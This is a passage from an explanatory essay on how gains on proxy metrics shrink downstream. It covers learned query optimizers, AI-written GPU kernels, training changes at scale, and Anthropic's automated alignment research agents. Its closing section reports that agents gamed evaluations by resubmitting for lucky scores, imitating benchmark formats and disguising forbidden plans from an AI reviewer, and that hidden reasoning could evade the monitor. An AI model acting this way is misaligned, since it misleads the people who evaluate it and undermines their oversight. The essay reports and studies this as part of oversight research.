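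PostgreSQL generally beat the learned optimizers. On the first kind of split, which should be the easiest for a learned optimizer, Bao's plans ran about as fast as PostgreSQL's, but Bao spent 8.5 seconds longer on planning and was 25% slower overall. LEON's plans ran in 58 seconds but took about 9.6 hours to choose. Neo took almost four times as long as PostgreSQL on these splits but matched it on two of the three random ones, so results from a single split can be misleading. When whole templates were new, some of Neo's and Balsa's queries timed out. Only HybridQO clearly beat PostgreSQL on some splits.

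The baseline's settings also matter. PostgreSQL's default working memory is only 4 MB, and the experiments behind Neo and Bao used that default. Lehmann and colleagues raised it to 4 GB. The experiments on Balsa and LEON also disabled two of PostgreSQL's methods for reading tables, without explaining why. When Lehmann and colleagues disabled the same methods on PostgreSQL alone, one query ran 5.5 times faster and another took 2.4 times as long. A learned optimizer's apparent gain over PostgreSQL can therefore depend on which methods PostgreSQL is allowed to use.

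These results do not show how much of each original gain came from a favourable split or a weak baseline. Lehmann and colleagues changed several conditions at once and say that direct comparisons with the earlier results are impossible. For example, Bao's original training included 2,500 additional queries that were missing here. The evidence better supports their narrower conclusion that none of the five systems consistently beat a well-configured PostgreSQL.

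*Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned estimators reduce Q-error on benchmarks but that companies have not widely adopted them. It cites a report from Microsoft of limited gains in production from a system similar to Bao. It adds that a better average may not be enough, because users rarely notice when a query gets faster but quickly complain when one gets slower. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) also describes industry as hesitant, with a few exceptions such as Google's BigQuery, which uses records of how earlier queries ran to plan later ones.

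Language models can now suggest rewritten queries that should return the same rows in less time. In *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify Soundness of LLM-Based Query Rewrites*, Narasayya and Chaudhuri (2026) propose using the optimizer to check that such a rewrite is correct. A correct rewrite can still be slower than the original query, so it also needs a timing test.

### Building a better proxy

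Running 146 queries for hours is too slow for someone who wants to compare many versions of an estimator. Han and colleagues therefore propose P-error, which measures the damage that wrong estimates do to the plan:

P-error = cost of the plan chosen with the estimates / cost of the plan chosen with the true counts.

Both costs use the true row counts, so the estimates affect only the choice of plan. In the print example, the large improvement leaves P-error at 1, while the small one cuts it from 10 to 1. Once the true counts are stored, anyone can compute P-error without running the queries.

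Across the estimators Han and colleagues tested, median Q-error correlated with running time at only 0.04, compared with 0.81 for median P-error. Both figures come from a few estimators on one set of queries. P-error also leaves out planning time, so it would not reflect the slow planning that made FLAT a poor choice for short queries.

It would be natural to train a model to minimize P-error directly, but the usual training methods need to know how a small change in each estimate affects the score. Most small changes leave the plan, and therefore the P-error, exactly as it was. Negi and colleagues solve this by treating the possible plans as an electrical circuit. Each join is a wire whose resistance is its estimated cost. One unit of current flows from the start of the query to the finished result and divides among all the plans, with more of it taking the cheaper ones. The training loss,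 called Flow-Loss, is

Σ (true cost of join e) × (current through e)².

The current shifts slightly whenever an estimate changes, so the model always has a direction in which to improve. The loss is lowest when the estimates produce the same current as the true costs would.

The print example reduces to two parallel wires. Before the small improvement, the estimates of 3,300 and 3,000 send 48% of the current through the better plan and 52% through the worse one. The loss is 1,000 × 0.476² + 10,000 × 0.524², or about 2,970. Lowering the better plan's estimate from 3,300 to 2,900 reduces the loss by about 296. The large improvement, which cut a Q-error from 100 to 1, reduces the loss by only 89, from 998 to 909. Training on this loss would therefore give more weight to the correction that changes the plan.

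Negi and colleagues trained the same models with Q-error and with Flow-Loss. On test queries from familiar templates, one model had a 90th-percentile Q-error of 83.4 when trained with Flow-Loss and 10.5 when trained with Q-error. Both versions cut PostgreSQL's average running time by about a third, nearly as much as the true row counts did, so much of the extra accuracy did not make queries faster. On the same queries, training a second model with Flow-Loss instead of Q-error reduced the average plan cost from 6.4 to 5.5 million units, but the average running time rose by about 3%.

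Flow-Loss helped more with unfamiliar templates, where queries ran up to 1.5 times faster than with Q-error training. Of the ten ways of dividing the templates, some showed clear gains, others showed smaller losses and many showed little difference. Training also took three to five times as long.

A proxy can thus be redesigned to follow the downstream metric more closely, but gains in the new proxy still need to be checked against running time. Some later work reports both a proxy and running time. *ALECE* (2023), a paper on another learned estimator, reports P-error but treats total running time as the most important measure. *LpBound* (2025) reports both estimation errors and PostgreSQL's running times on the 20 slowest queries.

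## How much of the speedup from AI-written GPU kernels reaches the whole model?

A large AI model runs as a long sequence of GPU kernels, each doing one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Running these models is expensive, so many research groups have built AI agents that write faster kernels. The local metric here is already running time, unlike Q-error for database estimators. But when Oliaro and colleagues installed agents' kernels in complete models, average kernel speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times produced average model speedups of at most 1.25 times. Most sets of kernels also failed to run correctly until the researchers removed some of the kernels.

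### Weak baselines

As with the learned query optimizers, a weak baseline can make a new kernel look better than it is. Many benchmarks use PyTorch, the most common software library for AI models, as the baseline and run it in "eager" mode, which executes each operation separately as the program reaches it. But companies usually serve language models with specialized engines such as vLLM and SGLang, whose kernels experts have already tuned.

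*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent and model on AMD GPUs. When the agents replaced eager PyTorch code, their average speedups ranged from 2.19x to 4.64x. When they improved existing kernels, most of them from vLLM, the averages ranged from 1.01x to 1.31x. The tasks also differed, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap, but a company that already runs vLLM benefits only from gains over vLLM's kernels.

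*InferenceBench* (2026) shows the same problem in a complete system. Agents had two hours and one GPU to set up the fastest possible server for a small language model. The best agent's server was 8.08 times as fast as plain PyTorch, averaged over four kinds of use. That was twice as fast as vLLM with default settings, but only 70% as fast as vLLM tuned by a simple automatic search over its settings in the same time. With up to 64 requests at once, the best agent's server handled 34 times as many requests per second as PyTorch, while vLLM with default settings handled 49 times as many.

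AI-written kernels often fail to beat even eager PyTorch. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 46.6% of the correct AI-written kernels were slower than it, and the median speedup was 1.0008 times. The share of slower kernels ranged from 18% on one type of GPU to 76% on another. In *Correct but Slow*, Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) studied 22 kernels written in two GPU programming languages. One kernel passed a widely used correctness check even though it ran 300 times slower than PyTorch.

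A weak baseline can produce a low survival ratio even if the new kernel works perfectly. Suppose a kernel takes 10% of a model's running time and an agent's version is 4 times as fast as eager PyTorch. Amdahl's law predicts a saving of 0.10 × (1 − 1/4), or 7.5%. If the serving engine's kernel is already 3.5 times as fast as PyTorch, the new one is only 1.14 times as fast as the kernel it replaces. The model's running time falls by 1.25%, so the survival ratio is 1.25/7.5, or 0.17.

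Baselines also improve over time. Oliaro and colleagues compared two versions of vLLM, released 127 days apart, on 13 models. On NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, the newer version increased the median model's throughput by 7% and made gpt-oss-120b 2.8 times as fast. A kernel that beat the older version might not speed up the newer one.

### How much of the running time new kernels can reach

A kernel's effect on the whole model also depends on its share of the running time. Agarwal and colleagues recorded every kernel that ran in seven AI workloads and classified each one by its name. They treated matrix multiplication, convolution and attention kernels from expert-written libraries as already optimal. They counted simpler operations, such as normalizing numbers or looking up table entries, as addressable, meaning open to improvement. Most of the remaining time went to overhead such as copying data.

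| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (language model), answering | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Qwen 14B (language model), training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Qwen 14B, answering | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| DLRM (recommender), training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 (image classifier), classifying | 36.8% | 46.1% | – |
| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | – |
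| DLRM, recommending | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The savings in the last column are projections from Amdahl's law. Agarwal and colleagues did not install the kernels in these models and time them. For the recommender, they wrote 12 new test problems, and the language model GPT-5.6 produced a faster kernel for five of them (41.7%), with a median speedup of 1.552 times. Assuming the same success rate across all the addressable time gives

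0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 0.0863, or 8.63%.

The figures for the two language models, Llama and Qwen, appear too high. The formula produces them only with the recommender's success rate and speedup. With the values Agarwal and colleagues give for general kernel problems, a 37.0% success rate and a 1.235-times speedup, the projected savings fall to 0.6% to 1.2%. That agrees better with their summary of roughly 1% for transformers, which include Llama and Qwen.

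The projection also spreads the successes evenly over the addressable time, but a single kernel takes 37.4% of the recommender's total time. Speeding up that kernel by 1.552 times would save 13.3% by itself. If the agent failed on it and had average success elsewhere, the saving would be about 3.1%. The projected saving of 8.63% is therefore an average over quite different possible outcomes.

Language models offer less room for speedup because they spend most of their time on matrix multiplication. The larger model, Llama 70B, had the smaller addressable fraction, with four matrix multiplication kernels taking 82.8% of its running time. The exact fractions will vary, since these measurements cover one batch size per workload, one type of GPU and few models, but they show that the same kernel-writing skill can be several times more useful in one kind of model than in another.

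### Installing one kernel in a serving engine

*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that replaces kernels inside a running serving engine without changing the engine's code. In a test on a normalization kernel in SGLang, serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the replacement mechanism itself added less than 0.8% to the time per request.

With 64 requests at once, the expert-written library kernel took 0.0112 milliseconds per call and each request took 934 milliseconds. With a kernel written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, those times rose to 0.0160 and 939 milliseconds, and with GPT-5's kernel they rose to 0.0247 and 1,055 milliseconds. Xing and colleagues conclude that kernel efficiency carries over directly to the whole system. However, both AI-written kernels were slower than the library's, so this test shows that a slowdown can carry over but doesn't establish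 whether a speedup would.

The sizes of the losses do not match the kernel timings either. GPT-5's kernel added 2.8 times as much time per call as Gemini's (0.0135 milliseconds against 0.0048). If each request used the two kernels equally often, GPT-5's should also have added 2.8 times as much time per request, but it added 24 times as much (121 milliseconds against 5). The request times are averages over only four requests, so noise may explain part of the mismatch. The kernels may also have behaved differently inside the engine than alone.

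### Installing complete sets of kernels

Oliaro and colleagues ran a much broader test with their FastKernels benchmark, which has 384 tasks from 47 model architectures: 108 single operations, 155 groups of operations, 74 complete layers or blocks, and the 47 whole models. They tested agents on 11 of the models, including language models, an image generator, an object detector and a protein-structure predictor. Each agent had to optimize 132 kernels on B200 GPUs. The baseline was the kernel that production software uses, and the input sizes were recorded while the models ran real workloads.

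The five agents spent about 6,900 hours in total. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, running here on the models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. KDA and AKO both use Claude Opus 5 and add planning, review or repeated rewriting. KDA also uses GPT-5.6 as a reviewer. Dr. Kernel is a much smaller model trained specifically to write kernels.

A kernel counted as a winner if it gave correct outputs in every tested case and was on average at least as fast as the production version. The table shows results for kernels the agents wrote independently of each other. The first three columns are speedups averaged across all correct kernels, and "removals" means taking out kernels that made a model fail.

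| Agent | Single operations | Groups of operations | Layers and blocks | Models correct with all winners | Models correct after removals | Average speedup of those models | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× | 1.11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× | 0.63 |
| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× | 0.42 |
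| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× | 0.35 |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× | 0.11 |

Before installing the winners in complete models, Oliaro and colleagues activated all of each agent's winners together (composed mode). Of the 71 winning layers, 26 (37%) then gave wrong results or failed, including 13 of Codex's 18. The same happened to only 29 (12%) of the 246 winning groups of operations, which contain fewer replaced parts. Some layers that still worked had become slower, with KDA's losing 12% of their speedup on average and AKO's losing 14%.

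Agents produced 80 correct winning layers in sequential mode, where they can fix conflicts with their own smaller kernels as they go, and 45 in composed mode.

### Why most sets failed in the full model

Each of the five agents produced an independent set and a sequential set of winners. Oliaro and colleagues installed each set in each of the 11 models, for 110 installations. Only 22 ran correctly without changes, while 72 crashed, 15 produced badly corrupted outputs, and one ran but fell short of the required accuracy.

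To judge accuracy, they measured the difference d between the outputs of the modified and unmodified model. They set a tolerance g that covered 95% of the differences between two runs of the unmodified model. An output scored 1 if d was at most g and 0 if d was 0.5 or more. In between, the score was

(0.5 − d) / (0.5 − g).

A model needed an average score of at least 0.9 to count as correct. With AKO's independent kernels, an image generator ran without crashing, but its average difference was 0.132, against a tolerance of 0.001. That gave it a score of about 0.74, so it failed.

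When a set crashed a model or badly corrupted its outputs, the researchers removed the responsible kernel and tried again. They identified the cause of 245 removals:

- 127 kernels (52%) crashed on inputs that arose in the running model.
- 84 (34%) conflicted with the compiler that PyTorch uses to combine and speed up operations. For example, some called outside code that the compiler could not follow.
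- 27 (11%) ran but produced wrong outputs.
- 7 (3%) froze or failed to load.

The number of crashes is less surprising given how few cases the kernel test covered. The 11 models produced about 87,700 distinct combinations of settings and input sizes, and the kernel test used 582 of them, at most five for each type of operation. A kernel could pass all of its cases and still crash on another size. Younesian and colleagues similarly found that when agents wrote kernels from scratch, the share of correct kernels fell substantially on input sizes the agents had not seen.

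Wrong outputs were rarer but harder to detect with a kernel test. With some sets of kernels that passed every test, the image generator produced only textures and a video model produced invalid numbers. The kernel test accepted an output if 99% of its values were within tolerance, and it mostly used random inputs. Small errors could therefore pass and build up over many layers, although Oliaro and colleagues do not trace these failures to this.

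The low success rate also reflects the size of the sets, which averaged 14 kernels per model, because one failing kernel was enough to stop a model. If each kernel independently had an 11% chance of failing in a given model, all 14 would work only about 20% of the time, which matches the 22 successes in 110 attempts. Most kernels did not cause a failure, and after removals, 82 of the 110 installations ran correctly.

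Writing kernels sequentially did little to prevent these failures. The sequential sets worked unchanged in 12 of 55 installations, and the independent sets in 10 of 55. Sequential writing addresses conflicts between an agent's own kernels, but most removals came from unfamiliar inputs and compiler conflicts.

### Separating shrinkage from breakage

In the models that ran correctly, the average speedup for each set ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 times. Individual results varied more. The object detector became up to 2.2 times as fast and the protein-structure predictor up to 1.7 times, but large language models stayed within 6% of their old speed.

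Amdahl's law assumes that each new part works and keeps its speedup when other parts change, so it cannot explain why 88 installations failed unchanged, why 26 layers broke in combination, or why KDA's and AKO's surviving layers lost speed.

It also does not predict that installing faster kernels will slow a model down. This happened with GLA, a small language model that uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Even after two of Codex's independently written kernels were removed, GLA ran at only 74% of its original throughput, although every remaining kernel had been at least as fast as the production version in its own test. One of KDA's sets of kernels ran correctly in the protein-structure predictor without any removals but cut its throughput to 62% of the original. The tests may have given too little weight to the sizes these models use most, or the kernels may have interfered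 with other parts of the system, but the published results do not show which.

The rest of the gap between kernel and model speedups is harder to explain. Oliaro and colleagues do not publish each kernel's share of each model's running time, so readers cannot calculate survival ratios from their results. The averages of 1.6× to 6.6× also count every type of operation equally, whether it takes half of a model's time or almost none. Dividing the gain from a 1.25× model speedup by the gain from a 6.6× kernel speedup would therefore not give a survival ratio.

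For large language models, Amdahl's law could plausibly explain most of this remaining gap. A model speedup of 1.06 times cuts running time by 5.7%. If the installed kernels were 1.8 times as fast as the old ones, they would produce that saving if the old ones took up only about 13% of the running time. That share is between the addressable fractions that Agarwal and colleagues measured for Llama 70B and Qwen 14B. But the agents also rewrote complete layers, which take up much more of the running time, so the expected gain depends on which of those rewrites remained after the removals.

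The larger gains also fit this explanation, since Oliaro and colleagues report that they appeared where the rewritten kernels dominated the running time. A proper test would require measuring each surviving kernel's share of the running time in the original model and its speed on the inputs it receives in the model. Timing the broken kernels in isolation cannot show how much speed the models lost when those kernels were removed, because they never ran correctly inside the full models.

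### Why the ranking of agents changed

Claude Code did better than KDA in the kernel tests. Its kernels were faster on average at all three levels, and it had at least as many correct ones. But in complete models, KDA's independent set scored 1.11 and Claude Code's scored 0.35.

The score is the product of average speedup, average correctness and the proportion of models that ran correctly, with each type of model counted equally. It is 1.13 × 0.98 × 1.00 for KDA and 1.09 × 0.61 × 0.52 for Claude Code. Almost all of the difference comes from reliability. KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models after some were removed, while Claude Code's worked in six.

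A model that fails lowers both the correctness factor and the proportion of working models, so the score counts the same failure twice. Without the correctness factor, KDA would still lead the other agent, but by about two to one instead of three to one.

The score can also favour an agent that changes very little. Dr. Kernel made the models slightly slower, yet it ranked above AKO's independent set, whose working models were 1.15 times as fast. Dr. Kernel produced far fewer winning kernels, so fewer could cause a failure. A model with no new kernels would score about 1, so only KDA's two sets did better than making no changes. In practice, a company could keep the old kernels wherever the new ones fail, so the score probably understates how useful the other agents' kernels are.

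### Agents that edit the serving engine

Agents can also optimize the serving engine's code directly, and researchers can judge the result by the speed of the whole server. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the problems behind 54 past improvements to vLLM and SGLang, then compared each agent's server with one containing the human engineer's solution. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed.

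An agent succeeded on speed if its server was at least as fast as the human version, within a 5% margin. Agents did this in 100 of 216 attempts, but a language model judged that in 15 of those 100 the agent had not changed the right part of the code. Some of the 15 may have improved speed in another way, while others may have done nothing useful, because an unchanged server also passes if the human's improvement was smaller than the margin.

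In one of the 15, the agent's patch sped up a 9-billion-parameter language model as much as the human solution did, but the model's accuracy on a test fell from 32% to 0%. The patch had hard-coded the dimensions of some internal data, which made the outputs meaningless. In the 85 cases where the agent sped up the right part of the code, accuracy stayed within the allowed range.

Nangia and colleagues excluded changes that affected more than about ten files, so their results provide little evidence about redesigns of a whole engine. *InferenceBench* let agents redesign the whole engine, but the agents built their servers on vLLM in 169 of 180 runs. Only 117 of the 180 runs ended with a server that passed the checks on answer quality and rule-breaking. Some agents measured a fast, working configuration during the two-hour run but left a broken server at the end.

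### Newer agents

More recent models write better kernels. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave a general coding agent, mostly using Claude Fable 5.1, only a goal and a few constraints. The agent's kernels beat expert-written libraries on 8 of 10 operations, with average speedups of 1.14 to 2.34 times. These libraries are a much stronger baseline than eager PyTorch, but *JustGoal* timed the kernels in isolation, so the results do not show how much faster a complete model would run.

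Chen and colleagues also tested whether KDA's additional tools still help. With Fable 5.1, their reproduction of a recent KDA version reached 95% of the simpler agent's performance when optimizing for a single input size. KDA's approach did help when the kernel had to handle every input size in a benchmark. This fits the FastKernels results, where KDA had the advantage because its kernels kept working in full models.

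These results also weaken the assumption that library kernels are already optimal. The simpler agent beat the official library on the attention backward pass, which models use in training. It was slower than the library on the forward pass, but a kernel from another AI system, AVO, ran 1.18 times as fast as the library's. As agents improve on such kernels, the addressable fraction will grow. Large language models would benefit most from faster matrix multiplication, which Chen and colleagues did not test as a separate operation. In Llama 70B, making the four main matrix multiplication kernels 5% faster would save about 3.9% of the running time, three times the saving that Agarwal and colleagues projected from all the addressable operations together.

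## Do training improvements found in small experiments hold at larger scale?

Training a large AI model is too expensive to repeat for every new idea, so researchers and AI research agents try ideas on small models first. The proxy metric is usually a small model's score after a short training run. The downstream metric is how well the same idea works on a larger model, on new data or in a company's own training system.

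The best guide to whether a training improvement will hold at larger scale is how often gains from human research have held up, because there is no formula for how much a gain should shrink as models grow. Amdahl's law doesn't apply here because it covers changes that speed up a known share of the work, and a new training method affects the entire run.

### Changes to the transformer

Most language models use a neural network design called the transformer. Researchers had proposed many modifications to it, but few were widely adopted. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented dozens of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. They trained each model on web text, then tested it on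 language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each design separately to translate English into German.

Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Some of those that helped were minor, such as a different activation function (a formula that the network applies to its intermediate results). Others had drawbacks, as one variant needed 1.1 billion parameters and another trained almost 40% more slowly. Several of the helpful modifications came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests, so a modification's benefit may depend on details of the surrounding code.

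Poor reimplementation could also explain the result, so Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. The modifications might also have needed different training settings, so the researchers tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. The best reduced its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard transformer had reached 2.182 without such a search. Testing one variant doesn't rule out this explanation for the others.

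That study tested transfer between codebases and tasks, but not between model sizes. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters and then some of them at 3 billion. (Their count of 20 includes the unmodified model.) They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests. Across three runs of the unmodified model that differed only in random starting point and data order, this average had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

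At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications beat the unmodified model by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by at least as much, and seven showed no clear difference. When 19 changes are tested, some will look good by chance. Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters, producing invalid numbers early in training in three separate runs. The cause is probably a known weakness of this type of design, in which variation in the network's internal values grows from layer to layer. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Softpick still helped by about 0.9 points, as it had before. Six other promising modifications also beat the unmodified model at the larger size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

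But the ranking changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth among these seven, and the best was now a combination whose effect had been within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters. The small experiments were therefore a better guide to which changes help than to which one helps most. Even this conclusion rests on one run of the unmodified model at the larger size. If that run scored worse than usual by chance, all seven modifications look better than they are.

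The choice of proxy also mattered, because loss could hide a large drop in accuracy. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model modified to use Sigmoid Attention finished training with a loss only 2.4% higher than the unmodified model's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower.

### Why faster optimizers lose their lead

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW has long been the standard, and the inventors of newer optimizers often report training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these newer optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 520 million parameters, and a few of the best at 1.2 billion.

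They measured speed by the amount of text a model needs to reach a given loss. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β.

Here L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and α, B and β are constants. If a new optimizer reaches some loss after D_new tokens, the curve gives the number D_AdamW that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is then

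D_AdamW / D_new.

The best optimizers achieved speedups of up to 1.4× on the smallest model, which saves 29% of the training tokens, but only about 1.1× on the largest, which saves 9%. If we take the small model's saving as the prediction for the large one, the survival ratio is about 0.32.

Even the remaining 9% may not save any time, because the comparison is based on tokens and the newer optimizers can take up to 10% longer per step, which would cancel a 1.1× speedup. The models trained with them also did no better on other tests. At 1.2 billion parameters and the largest amount of data, the model trained with the new optimizer Muon averaged 66.98% on ten tests, compared with 67.15% for the one trained with AdamW.

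Much of the difference between these results and the original claims comes from weak baselines, as with the learned query optimizers and the GPU kernels. Papers on several new optimizers had used an AdamW recipe adapted from OpenAI's GPT-3 as their baseline. When Wen, Hall and colleagues changed only the recipe's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

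Using the same settings for both optimizers can make the comparison unfair. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The length of training matters too. Researchers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as it falls, so researchers who stop both runs early may pick the wrong optimizer. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

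It is less clear whether size itself reduces the speedup. Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolated from their results that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the size of their largest model. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speedup of around 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The difference was the use of specific rules to adjust the hyperparameters as the models grew, including making weight decay inversely proportional to the network's width.

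Both studies used well-tuned AdamW as the baseline, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the disagreement. Wen, Hall and colleagues lacked the compute for a full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters, so they extrapolated the settings from smaller models. When they ran a full search for AdamW, the loss with the extrapolated settings was within 0.003 of the best. If the extrapolated settings suited Muon less well, its speedup would look too small, so tuning may explain at least part of the apparent effect of size.

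### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

AI agents now do this kind of research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and its technical companion, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents' task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Anthropic chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

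The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. They had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

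For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

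The agents could have their predictions scored without limit, so the best method may partly fit the specific test questions. To see whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of them to judging solutions to math problems and judging computer code. They allowed new hyperparameters but no other changes to the methods.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. The researchers excluded solutions in which agents had taken shortcuts around the task.

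The final test applied one idea to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which chatbot answers are more helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it as one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78. The failure doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have performed.

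The tested method assumes that any of the teacher's labels may be wrong. It prompts the untrained student with the same question in several ways and uses the answers to estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong. It then calculates a corrected probability for each label and trains the student on these probabilities. Finally, it uses the trained student's predictions to help correct the labels again.

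This works only if the untrained student has strong preferences between answers. When the researchers asked the untrained version of Sonnet 4 to choose between two answers, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect an elicitation failure, meaning that their questions may not have drawn out all of the model's knowledge. They asked for an immediate choice of A or B and didn't try letting the model reason first.

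The result is weak evidence about the agents' work in general, because it comes from one idea and an early attempt to apply it. It also isn't evidence of reward hacking, since the method, as published, is an ordinary statistical correction that would be useful wherever the student's opinions are informative. But it fits the researchers' own observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to find them.

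### Methods that held up on larger models

An August 2026 study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had better results. The researchers asked agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. The agents trained models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes.

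The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model gives honest answers 40% of the time and training raises this to 85%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.45/0.60). The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 60% with an ordinary average, but zero here. This made it harder to score well by exploiting the peculiarities of one benchmark.

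The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and the researchers withheld another benchmark entirely. A separate program scored the trained models and rejected any that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method improved the result on the withheld benchmark. The researchers then used selected methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size, and the gains remained. They had used the withheld benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on these larger models, which slightly weakens the evidence that the gains hold at larger scale.

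Petri, an automated tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, was not used to select the methods. In its conversations of one, three and five turns, the selected methods reduced almost every unwanted behaviour in both the original models and the larger ones.

The agents also did better than human researchers, though under unequal conditions. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. The agents' results were the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their advantage comes from luck.

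In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

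The solution used only about 2,400 training examples. The experiment shows that an agent can find effective training data for a large commercial model, but it doesn't test whether gains carry over from small models, because the agent worked on the large model from the start. The Petri score was also the one the agent was trying to raise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured only the ten chosen behaviours and did not test whether the improvements would last through further extensive training.

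### Cheating in the August study

Before an agent could train a model, another AI system read the agent's code and rejected methods that broke the rules, such as those that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating and found 39 cases (2.4%).

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases belonged to more than one group.

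None of the 39 cases of cheating that the monitor found became a reported result. One reached the top three for its behaviour, but it repeated a method that already worked well and got a lucky result. The gains on new benchmarks and larger models therefore do not depend on any of these cases.

The true number of attempts could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to do this, but an agent that hid its intentions could escape detection.

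### Gains that carried over and settings that reversed

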